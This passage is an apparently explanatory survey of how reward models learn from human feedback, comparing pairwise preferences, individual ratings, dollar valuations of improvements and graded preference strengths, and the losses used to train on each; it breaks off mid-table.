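The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible case, but it doesn't show that ordinal data usually lead to a bad choice. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. The problem arises only when choosing between models means accepting worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples while they trained a language model on preferences. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started. Some of those increases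 could reflect overfitting or mislabelled pairs instead of real trade-offs.

The arbitrary constant c(x) doesn't cause this problem. Every model answers every prompt, so a constant for each prompt adds the same total to every model's score and leaves the models' ranking unchanged. (Whether it also has no effect on reinforcement learning algorithms is a separate question.) Choosing the right model only requires the sizes of the gaps to be comparable across prompts.

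### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators what an improvement is worth in money. The annotator picks the better of two answers, then states the most they would be willing to pay to get it instead of the worse one. If that amount is w, the reward model minimises

(r_better − r_worse − w)²

This format is relative, because annotators compare two answers as with preferences, and cardinal, because they also give an amount that should mean the same on every prompt. Five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, but a rating of 5 doesn't mean that an answer is five times as good as one rated 1. The level is still unknown because c(x) cancels from this loss too. For example, an annotator might pay a lot to replace a terrible answer with one that is still poor.

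The researchers prove that, with enough valuations to cover every prompt and answer, maximising the learned reward selects the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that each additional dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

#### The dataset

The CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 valuations of response pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Five annotators supplied them, some undergraduates and others freelancers with labelling experience. The annotators didn't pay anything, and some valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. They reported that giving an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing a response. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation so that people who named larger sums wouldn't count for more.

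Only one person valued each training pair, so the data show little about how much people differ in how they value the same improvement. On a separate set of shared pairs, labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

Two of the researchers' quality checks are less convincing than they appear. They found that the distribution of the amounts was more sharply peaked than the logistic curve and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But in that model, the curve describes how judgements of the *same* pair vary, while these amounts come from different pairs.

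They also found that training on the amounts, rather than on preferences alone, reduced the mean squared error of predicted amounts for held-out pairs by 56%. This shows that Bradley-Terry gaps are poor estimates of stated value, but part of the improvement may come from learning the right scale. A model that predicted the average amount for every pair could also beat a model whose gaps were far too large. A measure that ignores scale, such as correlation, would show whether the improvement goes beyond scale.

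#### The experiments

The researchers tested the valuations with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the language model has become to write it since the start of training. Their cardinal version, CDPO, fits the gap between two answers' implicit rewards to the stated amount.

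In one experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask which model they preferred overall. CDPO selected an acceptable model, meaning one the labeller considered at least as good as the other, in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO's choice was acceptable 91.7% of the time and DPO's 33.3%. The last two percentages add up to more than 100% because some labellers were indifferent, which made both choices acceptable.

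This is the most direct test of the theorem, since it measures preferences over models. However, the same people supplied the amounts and the overall judgements, so they may have tried to make the two consistent. The researchers also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which could exaggerate the difference.

Another experiment replaced the labellers with an existing reward model. CDPO learned from the exact gap between the reward model's scores, and DPO only from which score was higher. The language model trained with CDPO got a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the DPO model did after more than 14,000. But the gaps contained no human error and the same reward model graded the results, so the experiment shows what perfect cardinal data could add without measuring what five labellers can provide.

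The last experiment used the real valuations to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. Except in the final row, the table shows how often each method gave the preferred answer the higher implicit reward on held-out pairs.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
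| Substantive improvements | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results fit the theory, because CDPO did no better on pairs overall but did somewhat better on the important ones and worse on style. The evidence is weak, though, because both methods were close to chance on most measures. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the increase from 3.8% to 5.9% is about ten more wins.

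The results also depended heavily on β, which in DPO controls how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01, CDPO's accuracy on all pairs rose to 65.0%, while DPO's was 50.0%. At 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, well below chance. The two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU.

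### Whether frequency can stand in for importance

A defender of preferences could reply that the theorem ignores the information in choice frequencies. It assumes comparisons without noise, so the developer always chooses the better answer, however small the difference. Real annotators are less consistent. If they choose the better answer more reliably when the difference is larger, and the relation between reliability and difference is known exactly, then enough comparisons reveal the differences in value. This is the usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model.

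Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often annotators prefer one answer to another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. That frequency depends on how easily annotators can tell which answer is better. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to an otherwise identical answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health advice to dangerously wrong advice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns almost equal reward gaps to the two pairs, although the difference in health advice matters far more.

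Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, provide a model in which this argument becomes precise. They let each answer have its own level r and its own spread s, which measures how much people's judgements of it vary:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every level and every spread by the same number leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the scale. If the two answers compared always share a prompt, the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a spelling correction with a gap of 1 and spreads of 0.3 wins 99% of the time, and so does a medical correction with a gap of 100 and spreads of 30. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the spread is the same everywhere.

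Fang and colleagues prove that two coarse judgements of single answers resolve the ambiguity. Suppose annotators report whether an answer exceeds a low threshold of 1 and a high threshold of 3. If 84% place it above 1 and 16% place it above 3, the only normal distribution that fits has a level of 2 and a spread of 1. Sorting answers into bad, acceptable and good can therefore supply both the level and the scale that comparisons lack, given enough judgements to estimate the percentages.

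Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that developers would have to know in advance how frequency relates to value. They consider a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the chance of preferring A is u_A / (u_A + u_B), where u is an answer's value. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give A a 75% chance, and so do values of 0.009 and 0.003. The chance depends only on the ratio of the values, so developers can't tell from frequencies whether a prompt offers a large benefit or a negligible one.

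This is the standard model with r equal to the logarithm of u. Adding c(x) to r multiplies the values of u on that prompt by a constant, so the unknown c(x) is harmless only if developers want to maximise r itself.

Asking annotators how much they would pay to correct an error can separate obvious but trivial errors from obvious and serious ones. But an annotator who overlooks a wrong dosage won't pay to correct it, and won't reliably choose the answer with the correct dosage either. Serious errors that are hard to spot require better-informed annotators, whatever the format.

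### Unlimited comparisons

Zhao and colleagues also show that the problem remains even if developers can collect unlimited, error-free comparisons throughout training. They treat a pretrained language model as a set of strategies for answering prompts. Further training determines which strategy the model uses for which prompts, but the model can't distinguish all prompts perfectly, so it has to use some strategies on many prompts.

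Here is their simplest example with numbers filled in. The model has three strategies and must use the same one for all three prompts.

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total but is not the best on any prompt. A strategy gets one Borda point for each rival it beats on each prompt, which gives A 4 points, C 3 and B 2. RLHF, which follows the Borda count here, would select A. A different algorithm could select C, but it would also select C if C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, when every comparison would have the same result and A would be best.

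Their general theorem covers any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For some objective, the trained model will fall short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, it depends on trade-offs between prompts, because a model that could choose the best strategy separately for every prompt would need only comparisons.

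Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model revisits and corrects its own reasoning, resembles strategy C. It helps when the model has made a mistake but looks unnecessary otherwise. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human annotators might judge differently, and the test excluded questions where backtracking determined whether the answer was right. Still, the result shows how pairwise judgements could discourage a habit that is useful overall.

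A small amount of cardinal data can remove most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which comparisons plus a few direct judgements of value keep the shortfall within a constant factor, however many strategies there are. The number of direct judgements needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Annotators could provide them by flagging especially poor answers or stating how much better one answer is than another. The result assumes accurate judgements, which human ratings can only approximate because they are coarse and inconsistent.

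## How often ratings and preferences disagree about the same answers

In HelpSteer2, preferences and differences in ratings had a correlation of 0.90, but the same people gave both judgements in one sitting. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two independently for *Peering Through Preferences* and found that they agreed on only about four in ten pairs of answers. Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one of the formats, and it was much rarer for the two to favour opposite answers.

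### Collecting the two judgements separately

Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023 that is far weaker than current ones, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from the same period, rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and, in separate queries, chose the better answer in each pair. About 42,000 pairs received both kinds of judgement.

The researchers also hired 26 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 of the pairs. Thirteen rated answers one at a time, and the other thirteen compared the answers in each pair. For each pair, the researchers combined the judgements of three people per format.

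They then converted the ratings into preferences, counting equal ratings as a tie, and compared them with the preferences collected directly. The two matched for 42.0% of pairs annotated by GPT-3.5-Turbo and 40.6% of pairs annotated by people, hence the paper's headline figure of 60% disagreement.

### Reversals and ties

The headline figure treats a tie against a preference as a disagreement, just like two opposite preferences. This table regroups the published percentages to separate them:

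| Result for a pair | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 27.7% | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Tie in the preferences only | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Only the bottom row contains real contradictions. A tie in the ratings mostly means a missing training pair, but a reversal means that a reward model trained on the ratings and one trained on the preferences would learn to rank the same answers in opposite orders.

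But the bottom row also makes ratings and preferences look more compatible than they are, because so few pairs had a winner in both formats. Among those pairs, the winner differed between formats 38% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 34% for people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Overall agreement is not far above chance. Given how often each format produced ties, unrelated ratings and preferences would have matched on about 38% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 33% for people.

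The number of ties depends heavily on the researchers' procedure. GPT-3.5-Turbo could not declare a tie when comparing answers. The researchers showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. Those ties may result more from the model's sensitivity to order than from the answers themselves. The people who compared answers could declare a tie but were told to do so sparingly.

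Ratings also tied because GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6. In the paper's worked examples, the average human ratings are rounded to whole numbers, which removes small differences. Ratings of 4, 5 and 5 average 4.7, and ratings of 5, 5 and 6 average 5.3, but both round to 5. Keeping the decimals would have changed the headline figure.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

People often disagree even when they use the same format, so some mismatch between formats is unavoidable. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's preference with the majority preference of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, the human ratings and preferences in the table agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

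Ratings from one group matched preferences from another group about as well as one person's preferences matched other people's. This comparison slightly overstates how well the formats agree. The 63.1% compares two combined judgements, which should be less noisy than a single person's, so it should be higher if both formats measured the same thing. Still, a large part of the 60% is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators.

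People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing what they had chosen before. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for answers they had originally called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. The sample is small and the answers differed in whether they used personal information about the reader, so the numbers may not carry over to other tasks. But 68% is close to the 66% agreement between human ratings and preferences in Bansal and colleagues' data, excluding pairs that were tied in either.

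Scores for single answers are unstable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched existing datasets for near-identical prompts and answers whose scores differed by at least 15 points. It found that typical annotators were routinely this inconsistent, not just a few unreliable ones.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, random variation is a less likely explanation, because the researchers used the setting that makes its output most repeatable. However, they told the model to think step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its choice when comparing answers. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the difference in format. Disagreement was lower with GPT-4, a stronger model, but its ratings and preferences still disagreed on 50% of pairs in a smaller check.

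### Why comparing can change a judgement

Ratings and preferences disagree more often when two answers are close in quality. Among pairs with different human ratings, the average difference was 1.58 points when people preferred the higher-rated answer and 1.28 points when they preferred the lower-rated one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 1.22 and 1.12. The people comparing answers were also more divided on the pairs where ratings and preferences conflicted.

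This fits two explanations. One is that random errors flip close pairs more easily than distant ones. The other is that when neither answer is clearly better, the result depends on which quality an annotator weighs most, and seeing the answers side by side may change that. Bansal and colleagues favour the second, and asked new groups of annotators to explain their judgements on 50 instructions.

In one case, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, with "peeling" as the context word. Neither answer contained a blank. The people who rated each answer separately checked it against the instructions and gave the first a 4 and the second, which was far too long, a 2. But two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them liked that it "manages to make a riddle out of it" and found the first boring in comparison.

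Examples like this make the explanation plausible but don't establish a consistent pattern. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher and pay more attention to accuracy when comparing, but in the peeling example the raters penalised the dense answer and the people comparing preferred it. Length doesn't explain the preferences either, since preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words in the human data.

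Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, a controlled experiment with model judges. They took pairs of answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, while keeping its content. The winner changed in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

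When the judges compared answers directly, they also usually picked a winner where they should have declared a tie. When both answers followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, and the judges were told to consider nothing else, separate scores tied for 85 to 93% of pairs, but direct comparisons tied for only 2 to 7%. In a further test, one answer broke a formatting instruction and sounded assertive. The larger judges' accuracy fell sharply when they compared the answers but stayed steady when they scored them. So scores were not harder to flip simply because they were coarse; comparison also shifted these models' attention towards style. These tests don't show whether people react as strongly.

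A further check by Bansal and colleagues suggests that seeing both answers together may matter more than whether the annotator gives a number or a choice. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers shown together and compared them with the ratings of single answers. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, about as often as ratings and preferences had.

### Later results with model judges

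*TrustJudge* comes closest to repeating the original measurement. Its researchers used the same definition of disagreement, including ties, on 10,800 pairs of answers to varied and often difficult questions, with ratings from 1 to 5. These are the disagreement rates for some of the judges:

| Judge | Disagreement between ratings and comparisons |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 23.3% |
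| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama | 58.8% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's disagreement rate is less than half of what Bansal and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of answers. *TrustJudge* used answers from many models and balanced the pairs across rating levels, whereas Bansal and colleagues' pairs all came from Alpaca-7B and so tended to be similar. Moving from a 5-point to a 100-point scale helped less, reducing GPT-4o's disagreement from 28.0% to 24.0%.

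*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) supports the idea that judgments are less consistent when answers are close in quality. It tested model judges on school texts and student essays that people had already ranked or scored. The judges were inconsistent mainly on close pairs, although every judge also had some trouble with pairs that people placed far apart.

The extra decisions in a comparison mostly contained no information on Tripathi and colleagues' matched answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a result more favourable to comparison, for answers that did differ. A judge scoring them on a supposedly fine scale used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of pairs tied. When GPT-5 compared answers directly on 7,000 pairs, it almost always picked a side, and its choices recovered real differences that the scores had hidden. Comparison thus seems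 to add information when the answers really differ and noise when they don't, and the annotation alone can't show which it has added.

People can produce more ties when they compare answers than when they judge each one separately. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators agreed more when they ranked translations side by side than when they marked the errors in each one separately. But ranking also led to more ties, which made subtle differences harder to detect.

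### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers had the same problem decades earlier when they asked people about their values. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) analysed an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a fuller report on the experiment, some respondents picked the three most and three least desirable of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and obedience, and then the single most and least desirable. Others rated the importance of each quality from 1 to 5.

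Among 973 parents, the two formats put values in almost the same order on average, with a correlation of 0.966 and honesty at the top in both. Earlier studies that the report reviews had found much weaker agreement for individual people, mainly because ratings let them score several values equally. Similarly, two formats for judging language models might agree on which of two systems is better overall but disagree on many of the individual pairs of answers that reward models learn from.

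Parents who valued independence more also tended to value obedience less in the rankings but more in the ratings, where the two underlying factors had a correlation of 0.68. The positive correlation is probably because some people rate everything highly. Rankings avoid this, but placing one quality higher pushes another lower, so some of the opposition between independence and obedience may come from the ranking task itself.

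Parents' education, income, occupation, race and religion accounted for 44% of the variation in their rankings on this dimension and 27% of the variation in their ratings. The format alone doesn't obviously explain this advantage of rankings. However, the report cites an estimate that ranking takes three times as long as rating.

Later mail surveys combined the two. Some respondents picked their most and least important values before rating all of them. Their ratings were more spread out than those of people who only rated, and related more strongly to other measures. So making a comparison first can change later ratings, and presumably rating first can also change later comparisons.

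### Why the match is closer in HelpSteer2

A tie in only one format occurs in about 19% of HelpSteer2's pairs, compared with 45% in Bansal and colleagues' human data. Several differences in design could explain this:

- **The same people gave both judgements.** A HelpSteer2 annotator who cared most about accuracy brought that priority to both tasks. Bansal and colleagues used separate groups, so differences between people added to any difference between formats.

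- **Annotators had just rated both answers.** That probably pulled their choices towards their ratings, which were already partly comparative.

- **The researchers removed more noise.** Besides averaging the most similar preferences, Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. The published comparison with ratings appears to leave these pairs out. Together, the two steps raised chance-corrected agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84.

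- **The answers probably differed more.** HelpSteer2's answers came from models of different strengths, while Bansal and colleagues compared samples from one small model.

None of these experiments separates the four. Doing so would require the same annotators to rate and compare the same answers several days apart, and also to repeat each task in its original format to measure the noise.

One study of human annotators does have the same people use both formats, although it concerns paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each category of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on a scale from 0 to 1). Each expert made many comparisons per painting but gave only one rating per quality, which would normally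 favour comparisons. The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so the formats evidently aren't interchangeable even when the same people use both.

### Evaluation favours the format used in training

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether using ratings or preferences affects the answers a user would receive. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its preferences. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected answers with those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and ties counted as half a win.

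Preferences looked like much better training data than ratings only when people compared the answers directly. In those comparisons, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings (a gain of 5.3 points) and 45.1% with the one trained on preferences (a gain of 11.2 points). When people rated the answers separately and the researchers compared the ratings, the gains were 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for preferences.

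The human results don't show a true reversal, because a difference of 0.7 points is about four instructions. Even the 5.9-point advantage in direct comparisons is not much larger than the uncertainty, because each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the order did reverse, and it kept doing so when the researchers varied the set-up. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003 for reward models trained on ratings and on preferences:

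| Set-up | Judged by ratings: trained on ratings / preferences | Judged by comparisons: trained on ratings / preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller reward models (RoBERTa-Large) | 47.7% / 42.0% | 43.9% / 47.3% |
| The same, with ratings converted into preferences | 46% / 42.0% | 45% / 47.3% |
| Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on the selected answers | 44.0% / 43.0% | 42.0% / 43.3% |

The middle row is the most informative because both of its reward models were trained on pairs with the same loss. The loss therefore cannot explain why each did better in its own format, so the difference must come from the judgements themselves. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied both the training data and the evaluation, so each reward model may have learned patterns in its judgements that appear in only one format. The margins in the bottom row are also too small to mean much.

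A judge's bias toward certain styles can distort a ranking of language models in the same way. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a test more assertive and had a Llama model judge them again. The three models rose sharply in the ranking based on direct comparisons and moved less in the one based on scores.

Arena-Hard also relies on direct comparisons, so it may favor reward models trained on preferences, as RewardBench does. A test of whether ratings and preferences work better together would be more convincing if people both rated and compared the resulting answers.

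## Recording how strong a preference is

Annotators who compare two answers can also report how much better the winner is. HelpSteer2-Preference codes the three strengths, from "slightly better" to "much better", as 1, 2 and 3. Like a plain preference, a graded preference compares two answers to the same prompt, but it also keeps some of the information that two ratings would give about the size of the difference.

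*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, reports that developers who collect grades most commonly reduce them to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, and that there is no standard way to use the grades. Researchers have proposed several ways, but they disagree about what a grade means and which loss to use.

### What a grade records

Grades of preference strength contain information. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) used four grades. On held-out pairs, the company's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of those marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. The last figure is not far above guessing. Annotators also agreed with each other more on pairs with stronger grades.

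That pattern fits two interpretations. A high grade might mean that the difference in quality is large, or that most people would choose the same answer. The two usually go together, but they can differ when an error is obvious but trivial, as Whitfill and Slocum argued.

HelpSteer2's instructions to annotators group different kinds of preference under the same grade. Wang and colleagues reserved "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference. They also told annotators who saw no other difference to prefer the shorter answer, so some slight preferences reflect only length. The top grade covers both a correct answer against a wrong one and a major difference in readability and formatting. A grade therefore can't replace Whitfill and Slocum's dollar amounts, which could value a medical correction much more highly than a better layout.

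### Three ways to put the grade into the loss

Write d for the gap r_chosen − r_rejected, so that the plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(d). There are three common ways to add the grade m:

- **Margin loss:** −log σ(d − m). *Llama 2* introduced this version, which subtracts the grade from the gap inside the logistic function.

- **Scaled loss:** −m log σ(d). Wang and colleagues multiply the whole loss by the grade. A "much better" pair then counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

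- **Soft labels:** −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Each grade gets a probability p that the chosen answer really is better. Afsharrad and colleagues, who trace this version to Apple's 2024 language models, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four grades.

One reason to use soft labels is that annotators often disagree. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that graders' preferences differed on about 20 to 30% of the data, mostly for subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. Labels that record every choice as certain overstate what one annotator's choice can show.

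The table gives the losses for a pair with the top grade, using m = 3 and p = 0.95. A negative gap means the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

| Predicted gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 1.26 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 2.90 |

Wang and colleagues use numbers like these to argue for scaling. At a gap of 1, the reward model ranks the pair correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.13. They worry that high losses on correctly ranked pairs could move the model away from correct predictions. At a gap of −3, a serious mistake, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss.

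The size of a loss is a poor guide to its effect, though, because training updates depend on the loss's gradient. The margin loss always pushes the gap between the two responses' scores wider, so it can't directly reverse a pair that the model already ranks correctly. Any harm would have to come from its effect on other pairs, which the model scores with the same weights.

The slopes do support a different version of the argument. The plain loss pushes towards a wider gap with a strength of 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.95 at a gap of −3. The margin loss raises these to 0.50 and 1.00, so nearly all of the increase is on pairs that the model already gets right. Scaling triples both, to 0.14 and 2.86, so most of the increase is on pairs that the model gets wrong.

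Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to reduce the influence of annotation errors, because errors are more common among slight preferences, which get the lowest weight. In their experiments, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, and those trained with the other two Bradley-Terry losses scored 91.5.

### What gap each loss aims for

Scaling the loss changes how much a pair counts but doesn't set a target for its gap. If 90% of annotators prefer A on a certain kind of pair, and they all give the same grade, the best gap is 2.20 whether that grade is 1 or 3. The weights matter only when the best gap differs between pairs with different grades. Suppose half the annotators find A much better and the other half find B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0. The scaled loss gives votes for A three times the weight of votes for B, so it is lowest when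 A leads by log 3, or 1.10.

This gives people with strong preferences more influence, but how much depends on the numbers that developers attach to the grades. If nine people find A slightly better and a tenth finds B much better, weights of 1 and 3 leave A ahead by nine votes to three. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead uses weights of 1, 3 and 10, which it takes from an earlier reward model called INF-ORM. With those weights B would win, ten votes to nine. (The paper calls its loss "Bradley-Terry with margin", although the weight multiplies the loss.)

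The margin loss favours larger gaps for higher grades. A "much better" pair with a gap of 4 has the same loss as an ungraded pair with a gap of 1. But the margin is only a soft minimum. A "slightly better" pair with a gap of 10 has a loss of almost zero, so the loss doesn't prevent the reward model from giving a slight preference a very large gap. The size of the margin also has no natural unit, and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes it with an adjustable coefficient.

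Soft labels are the only one of the three to set a target for each pair. As with choice frequencies, the loss is lowest at log(p / (1 − p)):

| Probability p | Target gap |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 |

The loss rises again once the gap passes the target. For p = 0.95, it is 0.20 at the target and 0.50 at a gap of 10. This prevents the gap from growing without limit, as it can with a plain preference from a single annotator. However, someone chose the probabilities that set the targets, and changing the top one from 0.95 to 0.99 would move its target from 2.94 to 4.60.

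### Margins in practice

Meta found that the margin improved its helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different answers. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, as a rule that sets a minimum gap between scores but no maximum would tend to do. Meta removed the margin for the next generation, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that a larger dataset contains more pairs that resemble each other, so the reward model can learn more about the size of the gap from how consistently one kind of answer wins.

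*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) examined the strongest preferences separately. Training loss fell faster on these pairs than on the rest, while validation loss rose, a typical sign of overfitting. Adding only a margin helped slightly on these pairs. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss, and combining them with a margin worked particularly well. The benefit of soft labels makes sense given the table of losses, since the model already scored the two responses in these pairs far apart and had more to gain from limiting that gap than from widening it. On the full dataset, adding a margin improved the reward model.

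### Learning the boundaries between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither margins nor weights come from a model of how people choose a grade. If the margin loss's σ(d − m) were the probability that an annotator picks a given answer with grade m, the values for all six possible judgements would add up to 1. They add up to 0.87 when the gap d is 0, and to 2.14 when it is 3.

Their alternative is ordinal regression, the method with learned cut points that can also correct the uneven steps of a rating scale. Here the cut points, or thresholds, divide the line of possible gaps into segments, one for each judgement. HelpSteer2 needs seven segments, running from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better", and so six thresholds. The probability that an annotator calls the first answer slightly better is

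P(slightly better) = σ(c₂ − d) − σ(c₁ − d)

where d is now the first answer's score minus the second's, c₁ is the threshold between "equal" and "slightly better", and c₂ the one between "slightly better" and "better". Training adjusts the thresholds along with the reward model. As an invented example, put the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on either side of zero. A gap of 1 then gives these probabilities:

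| Judgement of the first answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 18.2% |
| Better | 19.5% |
| Slightly better | 24.5% |
| Equal | 19.5% |
| Slightly worse | 10.7% |
| Worse | 4.7% |
| Much worse | 2.9% |

The *likelihood loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's judgement. For the top grade, it equals the margin loss with a learned margin, which is 2.5 in this example. The segments for the lower grades also have an upper end, so their loss rises when the gap is too large. If the annotator said "slightly better", the loss is 1.41 at a gap of 1 and 4.00 at a gap of 5, whereas the margin loss with m = 1 would be 0.02 at a gap of 5.

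Afsharrad and colleagues also test an *all-threshold loss*, which adds up a penalty for each of the six thresholds instead of using probabilities for the grades. Each penalty is large when the gap is on the wrong side of that threshold. For a "slightly better" pair, the gap should be above four thresholds and below the other two. A gap that is wrong by several grades is on the wrong side of several thresholds, so the total penalty grows with the size of the mistake.

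#### Why the thresholds need a penalty

The researchers prove that both losses have a flaw, and then fix it. If every training pair already lies in the right segment, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor lowers the loss. Training could therefore keep increasing them indefinitely without changing the ranking or the grades. In the example, a "slightly better" pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 1.41. Multiplying everything by ten gives a gap of 10 and a segment from 5 to 15, and the loss falls to 0.01.

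The researchers add a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. This keeps the thresholds small, and the scores stay small too because they have to fit between the thresholds. Without the penalty, both kept growing in the experiments. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps before eventually settling, and the researchers excluded models saved during those jumps from the evaluation.

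The thresholds can also be symmetric, so that "slightly worse" is the mirror image of "slightly better". This leaves three thresholds to learn instead of six. It is the right choice if swapping the two answers would reverse the judgement. That nearly holds in HelpSteer2, where the second answer won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because annotators favour the answer they read last, or because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

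### How learned thresholds compare with the older losses

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor HelpSteer3, which gives six combinations. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose pairs include subtle errors and differences in style. These are averages over the six combinations, calculated from the published results:

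| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
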